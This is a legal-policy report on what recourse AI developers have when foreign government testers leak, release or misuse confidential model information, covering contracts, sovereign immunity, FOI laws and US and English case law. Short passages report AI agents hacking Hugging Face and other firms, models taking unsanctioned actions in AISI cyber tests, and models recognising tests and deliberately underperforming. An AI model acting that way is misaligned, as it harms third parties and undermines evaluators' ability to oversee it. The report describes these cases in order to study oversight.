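# Legal recourse for AI developers when foreign government testers leak or misuse model information

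## What foreign testers receive and what can go wrong

Governments now run specialist bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, often before the models are released to the public. To test well, these bodies need material that developers normally keep confidential. When the tester belongs to another state or to the European Union, the developer's home courts may have no jurisdiction over it. It is unsettled what legal recourse the developer has if the material leaks. The practice dates only from 2023, and most of the relevant law on contract, trade secrets, state immunity, public access to records and official secrecy was not written with AI in mind.

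A foreign government tester is a state or EU body that evaluates an AI model whose developer is based in another country. Model information is anything confidential that the tester receives or produces about the model, such as passwords or test results.

### Who tests, and who can insist

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models only with the developer's consent. *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually follow, and that AISI already gets early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

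Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by voluntary agreement and sits within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. A foreign developer would therefore have trouble learning the ground rules in advance.

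Whether a tester is foreign depends on the developer. For OpenAI, CAISI is the home tester and AISI is foreign. For Mistral, the French developer, both are foreign. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a US parent, so the answer may depend on which legal entity signed the agreement.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, does not need a developer's consent to evaluate a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require developers to change or withdraw them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts these among the furthest-reaching powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Under *Article 92* of the Act (European Commission text), the office may evaluate a model when the documents it has gathered do not settle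 whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A developer that refuses access faces a fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026) reported that the Commission could open the first formal investigations that month, over AI agents that had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and three other firms.

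When testing requires a developer's consent, the developer can ask for terms before it sends anything, and it can send less next time if it dislikes how the tester behaves. It has no such bargaining power with the AI Office, but EU law imposes secrecy duties on officials even if no one negotiates them.

Politics can affect even voluntary testing arrangements. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. By mid-October it had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed an account in the Telegraph. A US company that wants to share a model with the UK government may therefore have to satisfy the US government as well as its own lawyers.

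### What the tester ends up holding

At a minimum, a tester gets access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send queries to a model and receive answers. The tester sees roughly what a customer would see, but earlier, and holds the credentials needed to use the API. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls this black-box access. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access extends to the training data, the development documents and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The study had Google's support and does not cover government regulators, but its categories apply well enough here because a model contains the same secrets whoever inspects it.

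Government testers want much more access than customers get. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote before it took its present name in February 2025, lists what the institute wants from developers. The list includes a "helpful only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch other safeguards on and off. It also includes fine-tuning access, which lets the tester train the model further on material it chooses. The institute asked for technical discussions with the developer's own evaluators and the results of the developer's internal tests as well.

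Government testers have already received at least some non-public material from developers. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. NIST says CAISI frequently receives models with reduced or removed safeguards. On paper, the AI Office can demand the most, since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to require source code, weights and whatever access the developer's own employees have.

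Testers also create information, including transcripts of each test, instructions for repeating any successful attack on a safeguard, and unpublished scores and draft reports. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that evaluators' work might yield systems more dangerous than the ones they received, and that it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that bear on national security. So a tester can know something about a model that the developer does not. The developer may not legally own such findings, and a confidentiality clause limited to what the developer "discloses" would not cover them.

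How much of the harm a developer can undo depends on what it has lost. It can cancel a stolen API key within the hour. It can usually repair a safeguard after someone publishes a way around it, though perhaps not before others have used the method. But it can't take back weights that someone has copied, or a training method that a rival's engineers have read about. Of these two, the training method is probably more likely to leak, because a document of a few pages is much easier to forward than a very large file of weights.

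### Leak, release, sharing and reuse

A developer can lose control of model information in four ways, and a legal claim that fits one may fail for another.

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure. It may be accidental, as when an official sends a file to the wrong address, or deliberate, as when an employee passes a document to a journalist or a rival. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside evaluation, including accidental exposure, compromised credentials, theft of the model itself and persistent access. The AI Security Institute described fairly serious precautions: regular attempts to break into its own systems, named lists of staff with access on a need-to-know basis, and code names for each main company and each pre-release exercise. These precautions lower the odds of a leak, and the named lists could also help a developer afterwards by shortening the search for the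 person responsible.

In AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, by eWeek's count. This was a testing mishap, not a leak of developer information.

A developer can also lose a secret when a tester releases it under a freedom-of-information (FOI) law. These laws let anyone, including someone who works for a competitor, request records that public bodies hold, subject to exemptions. If no exemption applies, the tester is legally required to release the document, which is normally a good defence to a claim that it broke a promise of confidence. The developer's best chance is to argue before release that an exemption applies.

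Onward sharing, in which the tester passes the information to another agency, another state or a contractor, is an ordinary part of how testers work. Evaluators from across the US government may take part in CAISI's tests, and NIST described a standing group of experts from several agencies, the TRAINS Taskforce, through which the evaluators give regular feedback. AISI has had a memorandum of understanding with its US counterpart since its early days and has run joint tests with it. The AI Office may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. In each case, the developer's agreement, if it has one, is with the first recipient. This is a problem because the second recipient may have made no promise to the developer and may be subject to a different FOI law.

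Finally, a tester may keep the information confidential but use it for a purpose the developer did not accept. For example, a developer might supply internal test results so that a government can judge biological risk, and officials might then consult them when negotiating a procurement contract or drafting an export rule. The developer may never find out about this use.

The risk is easiest to see for a European developer under the US arrangements. NIST said that CAISI's agreements aim, among other things, to give the government a clear understanding of the state of international AI competition. An American developer might welcome that, but a European one would be supplying evidence about itself to the government of its main competitors. The center's place in government is also shifting. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press account in which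 two former officials said the center's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Neither account alleges that anyone misused a developer's information, but a company that agreed to technical testing by a standards agency may reasonably wonder whether it would have agreed to the same testing by the White House.

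These events can also happen in sequence. For example, a tester might share a document with a second agency, which then releases it under its own FOI law. The developer then has a grievance against two bodies, each with a different defence.

### A test case and the six questions it raises

Suppose a US developer gives a foreign tester a technical report describing how it trained an unreleased model, and the report later reaches a competitor.

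The developer would probably call the contents a trade secret, which American and European law both define roughly as information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Showing the report to a tester in confidence should not end the protection. Sending it with no terms attached is riskier, because the competitor's lawyers will question whether that was a reasonable step. If the tester is British, the developer could also allege breach of confidence, an English claim against someone who misuses information received in confidence, even without a contract. In the leading case, *Coco v A. N. Clark (Engineers)*, the court asked whether the information was confidential in nature, whether the recipient got it in circumstances that implied a duty of confidence, and whether the recipient then used it without authority.

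Either claim must overcome sovereign immunity before an American court can rule for the developer. Under this rule, one country's courts may not hear claims against another country unless an exception applies. The developer has to get through six questions whichever route it takes.

1. What duty did the tester owe? It might come from a nondisclosure agreement (a contract that limits how a recipient may use and share information), from the general law of confidence, or from a statute that binds officials. A memorandum of understanding is weaker ground, since it usually records intentions and creates no legal obligations.

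2. Did the tester breach it? The competitor's possession of the report does not prove that the tester was the source. The developer's own staff had copies, and perhaps its contractors did too. Logs might settle the matter, but the AI Security Institute has asked for guarantees that developers will not log its tests, so that they cannot learn its methods. That is a sensible request from a tester, and it may leave the developer with less evidence about what happened during the test.

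3. Which court can hear the case? The developer will want one at home. The tester, its staff and most of the documents are abroad, and any agreement between the two may already name a court.

4. Does immunity apply? It can stop the case before anyone examines the leak. The developer then needs an exception, or a waiver, by which the state gives up its protection. Immunity of this kind shields a state in the courts of other states. In its own courts a government answers to its own rules about when people may sue it.

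5. What remedy is available? A court might award damages, order the return or destruction of copies, or grant an injunction, an order forbidding further use or disclosure. Courts are often reluctant to give orders to a foreign government, even where they have the power to hear the claim.

6. Can the developer enforce the result? A state's property generally has its own immunity from seizure, separate from the state's immunity from suit. A developer can therefore win its case and still collect nothing, unless the state chooses to pay.

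An unfavorable answer to any one of these questions can defeat the claim against the tester. The developer may still have a claim against the competitor, which is usually a private company with no immunity to plead. If the competitor knew, or should have known, that it received the training report through a breach of confidence, the developer may do better to sue only the competitor. The developer's prospects then depend heavily on where the competitor is and what the courts there are like.

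### Why damages cannot restore secrecy

Even if the developer wins on all six questions and a court awards it a large sum, the money can't restore the secret. A trade secret is valuable because others don't have it, and paying the developer doesn't make the engineers who read the report forget it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that a company had submitted to a regulator, the US Supreme Court reasoned that the right to exclude others is central to this kind of property, and that disclosure to others extinguishes the property right.

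Damages would be hard to calculate. US trade secret law allows a claimant to recover its actual loss, the defendant's unjust gain, or a reasonable royalty for the use. An unreleased model has no sales from which to measure a loss, and a government tester that leaked the report by accident gained nothing from it. A reasonable royalty is based on what a willing buyer would have paid for a licence, but a developer that treats its training method as its main advantage would not have sold one at any ordinary price. The leak may have saved the competitor a year of failed experiments, or the competitor may have been about to find the same method anyway. A court would have to decide between these possibilities based on conflicting expert testimony.

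Injunctions come closer to what the developer wants, but only while there is still something to protect. Before disclosure, an injunction can keep the report inside the testing body. If a single competitor has it, an order may stop that company from using or sharing what it learned, at least in countries whose courts will enforce the order. Once the report is on the open internet, an order can protect very little. Speed therefore matters more than the size of the eventual award, and a dispute over immunity can easily last longer than the information stays secret. If the report describes safeguards as well as training, a leak also harms people outside the lawsuit, and an award to the developer does not compensate them.

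## Three views of whether legal protection is enough

There are roughly three views on how far a developer should rely on the law when it shows a foreign government tester its training report. The sceptical view is that recourse against a foreign state is too weak to rely on, so a developer should share only information whose leak or misuse it could tolerate. The parity view is that officials' secrecy duties and the courts of the tester's country protect a developer about as well as they protect companies that give secrets to drug, competition and tax authorities. The practical view is that lawsuits matter little, because protection comes from limiting what the tester can access and from the tester's need for the developer's continued cooperation.

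Trade associations, ministers and scholars have publicly stated parts of these views, but none of those cited here has stated any of them in full, so the numbered premises are a reconstruction.

Much of the record comes from one European Commission consultation. It ran from 12 March to 9 April 2026 and concerned draft rules that covered, among other things, the AI Office's access to models (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). Two trade associations, CCIA Europe (*Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings*, 2026) and BSA (2026), objected to much of the draft. BSA's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, though they may not all share its position. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported deep access to models (Uuk, *Feedback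 on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). The Commission adopted the final rules in July.

### The sceptical view

1. Most agreements with government testers record intentions and do not bind the tester.
2. Where a tester has made a binding promise, sovereign immunity will usually stop the developer's home courts from enforcing it.
3. An FOI law can oblige a tester to release a document that it promised in good faith to keep.
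4. Once a secret is out, no court can restore it.
5. A developer should not count on a remedy that will probably fail, and that would come too late if it succeeded.

It follows that the developer should choose what to share as though it had no remedy at all.

The sceptic's argument relies heavily on the finality of disclosure, but finality alone would also be a reason not to share secrets with employees and cloud providers. Developers trust both with secrets every day, even though a secret leaked by either is just as hard to recover. If the sceptic is right, the difference is that employees and cloud providers are careful because they know the developer can sue them. So the sceptic also needs the premises about agreements and immunity to argue that a foreign tester feels no such pressure.

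*Bubbles over Barriers* (Silow, 2022) supports the immunity premise, though in a different setting. It argues that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, the US statute on suits against other states, blocks private claims over state-sponsored cyberattacks, including trade secret theft. Silow also thought diplomacy, sanctions and indictments insufficient, and wanted Congress to let companies sue over this kind of espionage. But the article is about hostile hackers, with whom victims can't negotiate beforehand. A developer invites the tester and can ask AISI to waive immunity before sending anything. The argument therefore holds for testers only if they refuse to waive immunity and no other exception applies.

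BSA comes closest to the sceptic's conclusion. It asked the Commission to remove third-party access to model weights, partly because forcing developers to grant it would set a precedent for governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law. It added that regulators elsewhere expect developers to keep weights under strict control, and cited a RAND report listing 38 ways to attack them. CCIA Europe called the draft's protections for business secrets disproportionately weak, and objected that the Commission would decide what to redact. But it also asked for longer periods to object and for a duty on outside experts to delete what they hold, requests that make sense only if legal safeguards can do some good.

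Google's Anita Chen said in undated remarks that submitting models for evaluation may conflict with security and the protection of trade secrets. This concern would apply to domestic testers as well as foreign ones.

The sceptic's advice is harder to follow when the tester is the AI Office, whose demands a developer can't simply decline. The developer's options are to contest them in court, keep the model out of the EU, or try to change the rules. This may be why the trade associations went through the draft almost clause by clause.

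### The parity view

1. Companies already give governments, including foreign ones, very valuable secrets. An American drug maker that wants to sell in Europe sends regulators there the details of its manufacturing process, and a company under investigation by a competition authority hands over internal strategy papers.
2. Few of these companies could sue the authority in their home courts if it leaked something.
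3. They manage anyway, because the law forbids officials to disclose what they learn and because courts in the authority's own country can hear a complaint.
4. Government AI testers work under similar duties and answer to similar courts.
5. A leak of model information would not be so much worse than a leak of those other secrets that the same protection becomes inadequate.

If these premises hold, the sceptic has shown only that AI developers are in the same position as many other companies that deal with foreign governments. Drug makers, for example, still file with foreign regulators even though they have no home court in which to sue them.

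The European Commission has not made this argument outright, but the text of its final rules comes closest. The rules require the outside experts it appoints to keep sensitive information confidential under the AI Act and to comply with the EU treaty's article on professional secrecy. When documents from one company are used in a case against another, the accused company gets redacted copies. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full versions, and they may not pass them on. Competition lawyers call this arrangement a confidentiality ring.

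The trade associations dispute the comparison. CCIA Europe said that giving officials every level of access a developer's employees have goes far beyond the standards in similar EU rules. BSA complained that developers get no oral hearing and no independent hearing officer, both of which are standard in competition cases. The lack of a hearing officer affects secrecy as well as the right to a defence, because in EU competition cases that officer can also rule on whether the Commission may disclose a business secret.

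Uuk also compared the AI rules with those of other EU agencies, mostly on conflicts of interest, and again found the AI rules weaker. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the drug industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five years. Uuk wanted stricter rules for AI evaluators eventually, but proposed letting people come straight from AI developers until August 2028, because so few others are qualified. The proposal would bar evaluators from having current ties to developers and make them wait 12 months before joining one. A developer might still be uneasy if the evaluator reading its training report had left a competitor a month earlier.

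Uuk also argued that the draft's confidentiality provisions served developers' interests and did little to inform the public, and asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations with trade secrets redacted. Someone who holds the parity view could accept that, since many regulators publish findings while withholding trade secrets, but each summary would add a risk that officials fail to redact a secret.

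The comparison also works better for some testers than for others. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, contrasted the AI Office's published legal powers with a US executive order of June 2026. The order lets the US government see certain models before anyone else if developers agree, but the threshold for which models count is classified. The classified threshold and the unreleased US testing framework both make the comparison hard to check.

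Companies' willingness to file with foreign regulators is also weak evidence that their secrets are safe there. A drug maker has to file in a country to sell its drug there, so it might file even with a regulator it thought careless. A patent may also stop a rival from selling the drug even if the rival learns how to make it, while a training method often has no protection except secrecy. Supporting the parity view therefore requires evidence that these authorities keep secrets, as well as evidence that companies file with them.

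### The practical view

1. A tester cannot leak, release or misuse what it never held.
2. A developer can usually let a tester do useful work while keeping the most damaging material, above all the weights, on its own systems.
3. A tester that depends on developers' consent may not see the next model if it is careless with this one, and it fears that more than a lawsuit.
4. Once access is limited and the tester has this incentive, a stronger or weaker legal claim makes little difference to the risk.

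Several groups agree with the part of this view that calls for limiting access. BSA argued that the AI Office could do its job entirely through API access with audit trails, joint testing, or secure environments that leave the weights in the developer's custody. It noted that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers offer outside evaluators such arrangements. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to try API access before anything deeper. The taskforce report by Hurel and colleagues, also published by RUSI, is based on familiar security principles, such as giving each evaluator only the access the work requires, for a limited time.

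The evidence on cooperation is mostly British. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes a minister who said in June 2026, after remarking that developers respect AISI: "That is why it has early access". In an April 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described close collaboration with companies and said more than 30 models had been tested. In January, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan had declined to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, citing commercial and security sensitivities. The practical view predicts this discretion, but officials who were simply obeying a confidentiality clause would probably act the same way, so his refusal doesn't show which explanation is right.

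None of these sources goes so far as to call lawsuits unimportant. Hurel and colleagues list contractual controls alongside technical ones, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) treats nondisclosure agreements as part of a toolkit that also includes technical and physical safeguards. Legal and technical protections overlap, since a contract can specify what the tester may access and when it must delete its copies.

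An institution's staff may also not share its incentive to cooperate. An AISI official who is about to join a rival developer has little reason to care whether AISI sees the next model. A developer also can't punish a leak it never traces, which is partly why the trade associations opposed the draft power to make developers switch off logging. BSA said that without logs a developer can't check that officials used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe added that the AI Act requires good cybersecurity, which depends on logs. Uuk defended the power because a developer that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, BSA proposed that both sides agree on a logging protocol in advance.

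The incentive is even weaker with the AI Office, because it can compel access. RUSI reported in a commentary that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

A tester may also lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. According to the same commentary, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order, as worded, would cover foreign testers. Washington later asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, again for reasons unrelated to a leak, though The Straits Times reported that it had dropped the request. The threat of losing access does less to encourage good behaviour if access also depends on politics.

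Limited access may also not be enough for the tester. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* summarises a May 2026 meeting that considered regulators as well as private evaluators, part of a project involving about 40 experts. Participants thought API access was no longer sufficient, because models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Testers may need to see a model's raw reasoning and its internal workings. Uuk gave an example from April 2025, when the evaluator METR warned that its test of OpenAI's o3 would not reliably detect a model that was deliberately underperforming.

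Hurel and colleagues pointed out that even someone who can only send queries to a model may be able to train a partial copy of it on its answers. They rated that risk as medium, and the risk of theft through direct access to a model's internals as high.

### What the Commission changed

The final rules show how far the Commission was willing to move on these objections.

| Point in the draft | What commenters wanted | Final rules |
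|---|---|---|
| Access to weights, source code and everything employees can reach | BSA wanted all three removed; CCIA Europe wanted API access preferred | All three remain |
| Power to make developers disable logging | Both associations wanted it removed; Uuk supported it | Remains, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require |
| Outside experts' security | CCIA Europe wanted mandatory, verified protocols | The Commission must assess an expert's protocols, and may dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets |
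| Choice of experts | CCIA Europe wanted a formal right to object | Developers may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' conflicts of interest | Uuk wanted mandatory public declarations | Experts must declare their interests |
| Time to object before the Commission discloses disputed material | CCIA Europe wanted extensions to the one-week limit | The limit is still one week |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks instead of 14 days | At least 21 days |
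| Oral hearing | BSA wanted a right to request one | Written observations only |

The Commission made concessions mainly on procedure and its outside experts, but kept the depth of access that worried the associations most. It did not bar the same expert from evaluating competing developers, although CCIA Europe had warned that this could leak trade secrets by accident.

Some of the procedural details support the sceptic's view. The Commission can overrule a developer's objection to disclosure and release the material as soon as a week after notifying the developer, which leaves little time to go to court. It may also treat information as non-confidential if the developer misses a deadline for marking or justifying its secrets. And a company that volunteers documents agrees that, if they are later used in formal proceedings, others may see them under the rules on access to the file.

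### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about law and partly about how testers behave. Someone who holds the practical view need not worry much about most of the legal questions, but FOI laws still matter because they bind even a tester that wants to keep a developer's trust. Different views may also be right for different testers. The practical view fits AISI, which depends on consent, better than it fits the AI Office, which is more naturally compared to a drug or competition regulator.

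| Question | Sceptical view needs | Parity view needs | Practical view needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do agreements with testers bind them? | Usually not | Either answer, if officials' duties apply without an agreement | Either answer |
| Can a developer sue a foreign tester at home? | Rarely | Either answer | Either answer |
| Will the tester's own courts hear a foreign developer, and act before a secret spreads? | No, or too late | Yes | Either answer |
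| Do FOI exemptions reliably cover model information, including results the tester produced itself? | No | Yes | Yes, or the tester holds little that would do harm |
| Do secrecy duties reach everyone who handles the information, and does anyone enforce them? | No | Yes | Either answer |
| How well do drug, competition and tax authorities keep secrets? | Their record is poor, or tells us little about AI | Well, and because of their legal duties | Well, but because of access controls and the need for cooperation |
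| Is a leak of model information much more damaging than a leak of other trade secrets? | Yes, for the most sensitive material | No | Either answer, if that material stays with the developer |
| Can a tester do useful work with limited access? | Preferably yes, or its advice ends serious testing | Either answer | Yes |
| Does the tester need the developer's goodwill, and do its staff act accordingly? | Not dependably | Either answer | Yes |

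## Whether agreements with government testers bind them

The documents that governments have published support the sceptic's first premise, that most agreements with government testers record intentions and bind nobody. But those documents are mostly general partnership statements, and the terms on which companies hand over models for testing remain private. These private terms matter most, and they may be binding even if the published agreements are not.

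### What the published memoranda contain

The UK has published three memoranda with leading developers, all in 2025: DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February, its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July, and its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December. The Australian Government (2026) signed a similar document with Anthropic.

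| Memorandum | Legal status | Technical sharing it foresees | Terms on confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Voluntary, not legally binding | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and security risks | None |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Voluntary, not legally binding | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | None |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Voluntary, not legally binding; runs for 36 months | More technical exchange, and priority access for AISI to frontier models | Compliance with data privacy law only |
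| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Statement of intent, with no intended legal effect | Exchanges with safety bodies, including Australia's AI Safety Institute | None |

All three UK memoranda are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which means they do not weaken any contract between the two sides. The phrase does not confirm that such a contract exists. The Australian text also allows separate arrangements.

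The privacy clause in the Google memorandum protects people whose personal data might be shared, but not a developer's training methods. The OpenAI memorandum may even encourage wider sharing, since it foresees work to "deepen knowledge across government" about what models can do, and a developer might reasonably ask how far beyond AISI its information would go. The parties probably dealt with confidentiality elsewhere, since ministers and chief executives signed these memoranda for the public to read. A developer that relied on one of them alone would have no promise of confidentiality.

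The parties to the Google memorandum are Google LLC of Mountain View, California, and the Secretary of State, acting on behalf of the Crown. AISI is therefore a foreign tester, at least in this partnership.

### What is known about the testing agreements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to have published any agreement under which it tests a model. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", which could mean contracts or informal arrangements, since people enter contracts voluntarily too. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a separate research memorandum covering shared data and ideas but did not include its text. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) said that the company would also share proprietary models and that it had worked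 with AISI on testing since November 2023. Google probably would not have sent models for two years without a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), but that is an inference.

The American agreements are slightly better documented. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 2024) described the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding (MOUs). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) called them non-binding, though this may only be the reporter's explanation of the term. The companies later renegotiated, and in May 2026 a spokesperson said the partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

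NIST described the arrangements it announced that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only as "agreements" and did not disclose their legal form or confidentiality terms. It did say that they allow testing in classified environments and that the drafters had made them flexible enough to keep up with AI progress. That flexibility would not reassure a developer that wants a strict limit on how the government uses its information.

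A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) would give a developer more legal protection to rely on. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment or information for joint research, and a statute allows the laboratory to keep certain results secret. NIST's announcements about the five developers do not mention a CRADA. When the center signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation, NIST headlined the announcement *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. The developers' agreements are therefore probably not CRADAs, although outsiders cannot be certain.

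The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite its agreement with a nonprofit after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

The legal form also matters because CAISI's future is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May 2026 that the center had no permanent basis in statute. A contract signed by an authorised official binds the United States and would survive the center's closure or a move to the White House. An informal understanding with the center's staff might end when they leave.

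None of this applies to the AI Office, which can compel access and so has little reason to negotiate a contract.

### What turns a promise into a contract

In English law, a promise becomes a contract when the parties agree on reasonably certain terms, intend to create legal relations, and each give something in return (consideration). Courts normally presume that businesses intend their agreements to be binding, but clear words to the contrary override the presumption. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), the House of Lords gave effect to a clause stating that a commercial arrangement was an honourable pledge and not a legal agreement. The UK memoranda contain equally clear words, so a contract claim based on them would almost certainly fail.

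Consideration should rarely be a problem for a testing NDA, because the developer gives access in exchange for the tester's promise of secrecy. If doubt remains, the parties can sign a deed, a formal document that binds in English law without consideration.

American law has similar requirements, and in both countries a document's title does not determine whether it is a contract. A "memorandum of understanding" with definite promises and no disclaimer could be one. But a contract with the US government also needs an official who had actual authority to make it. The government is not bound just because it let an official appear to have authority, as a private company may be.

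In *Liberty Ammunition, Inc. v. US* (2016), an appeals court held that an NDA signed on behalf of the Defense Department was unenforceable. P. J. Marx had designed a new bullet and, before showing it to the Army, asked how the government protected proprietary information. The officer in charge of small arms development promised to protect anything marked as proprietary and signed the NDA. Marx then handed over technical descriptions, test data and fifty sample rounds. His company later sued, alleging that the Army had used the technology in its own ammunition.

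The officer had no express authority to sign, so the court considered whether the officer had implied authority, which exists when an official could not do the assigned job without it. The officer met companies almost weekly but had signed fewer than five NDAs in over two years, so the court accepted that signing them was not integral to the job. Judge Newman dissented, noting that no witness had identified anyone else who could have signed, and asked whether inventors must now count an official's previous NDAs. According to the National Law Review, the government had argued at trial that none of the people who signed NDAs with the company held a contracting officer's warrant, the formal appointment to make contracts.

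CAISI is better placed than that officer to make a binding agreement. Agreements with developers are a large part of its work, so someone there must have the authority to sign them. The danger is that an evaluator without that authority signs an NDA at the start of a technical call because the developer's lawyer asked for one. A European company is especially likely to miss this problem, since it may assume that a senior official's signature on government paper is enough.

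English law is only slightly more forgiving. The Crown can be liable on the basis of an official's apparent authority if someone with real authority created that appearance, but the official's own claims to have authority are not enough. In *Attorney-General for Ceylon v Silva* (1953), the Privy Council refused to hold the Crown to a customs official's unauthorised sale of its property. AISI is a directorate, not a separate legal person, so an NDA should be with the Secretary of State, as the Google memorandum is.

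A contract may exist even without a signed NDA. In *Research, Analysis & Development, Inc. v. the United States* (Judge Baldwin, 1987), a company had already shown that the government broke an implied promise not to disclose its material, but the court upheld a decision to award no damages. Developers do not usually charge governments for testing, but the absence of payment does not necessarily defeat a claim. *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA* (Crowell & Moring, 2010) describes a case against the Marine Corps in which the government argued that a court could not award damages over a no-cost cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The judge rejected the argument and set the case for trial.

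### What Spectrum Sciences won

The best example of a company recovering money for a government's breach of confidentiality is Spectrum Sciences, a Florida manufacturer that sued the US Air Force. The two had a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) related to bomb assembly, with terms that worked much like an NDA.

In 2000 Spectrum spent its own money improving a conveyor system the Air Force used to assemble bombs. Guided bombs had become too heavy for the old equipment, and Spectrum's engineer worked out that a modified version of the existing lifting frame could carry 6,000 pounds instead of 4,000. That October the company signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to develop and test the improvements with the Air Force, hoping to sell the result. Under the agreement, the Air Force could share Spectrum's existing secrets only with employees and contractors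 who needed them for the joint project and had signed confidentiality agreements. It also had to consult Spectrum before publishing results. An appendix listed the improvements Spectrum had already made, and the company marked nearly all its drawings as proprietary.

In late 2002 the Air Force decided to hold a competition for a new conveyor. It put people from the joint project on the purchasing team without telling Spectrum. One of them asked Spectrum for photographs without mentioning that they were for a briefing on the purchase. The engineer writing the specifications had orders not to look at Spectrum's work, but attended briefings on it. In April 2003 the Air Force sent draft specifications to Spectrum's competitors, and officials went through them page by page with those companies before a rival won the contract.

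Judge Allegra (2008), in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States*, found that the Air Force had repeatedly broken the agreement. Some breaches took place entirely inside the Air Force, when project staff gave information to purchasing staff who did not need it for the joint work. That part of the ruling is encouraging for a developer worried about misuse, because it did not depend on a leak outside the Air Force.

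The government argued that the agreement did not cover Spectrum's earlier designs because the CRADA required the Air Force to consent in writing before receiving them, and it never had. Allegra replied that the appendix supplied the consent, and that officials had taken the material for years without insisting on it in writing. The government also relied on a clause under which Spectrum bore its own costs even if the Air Force broke the agreement. That clause stopped Spectrum from recovering its development costs but did not bar other damages.

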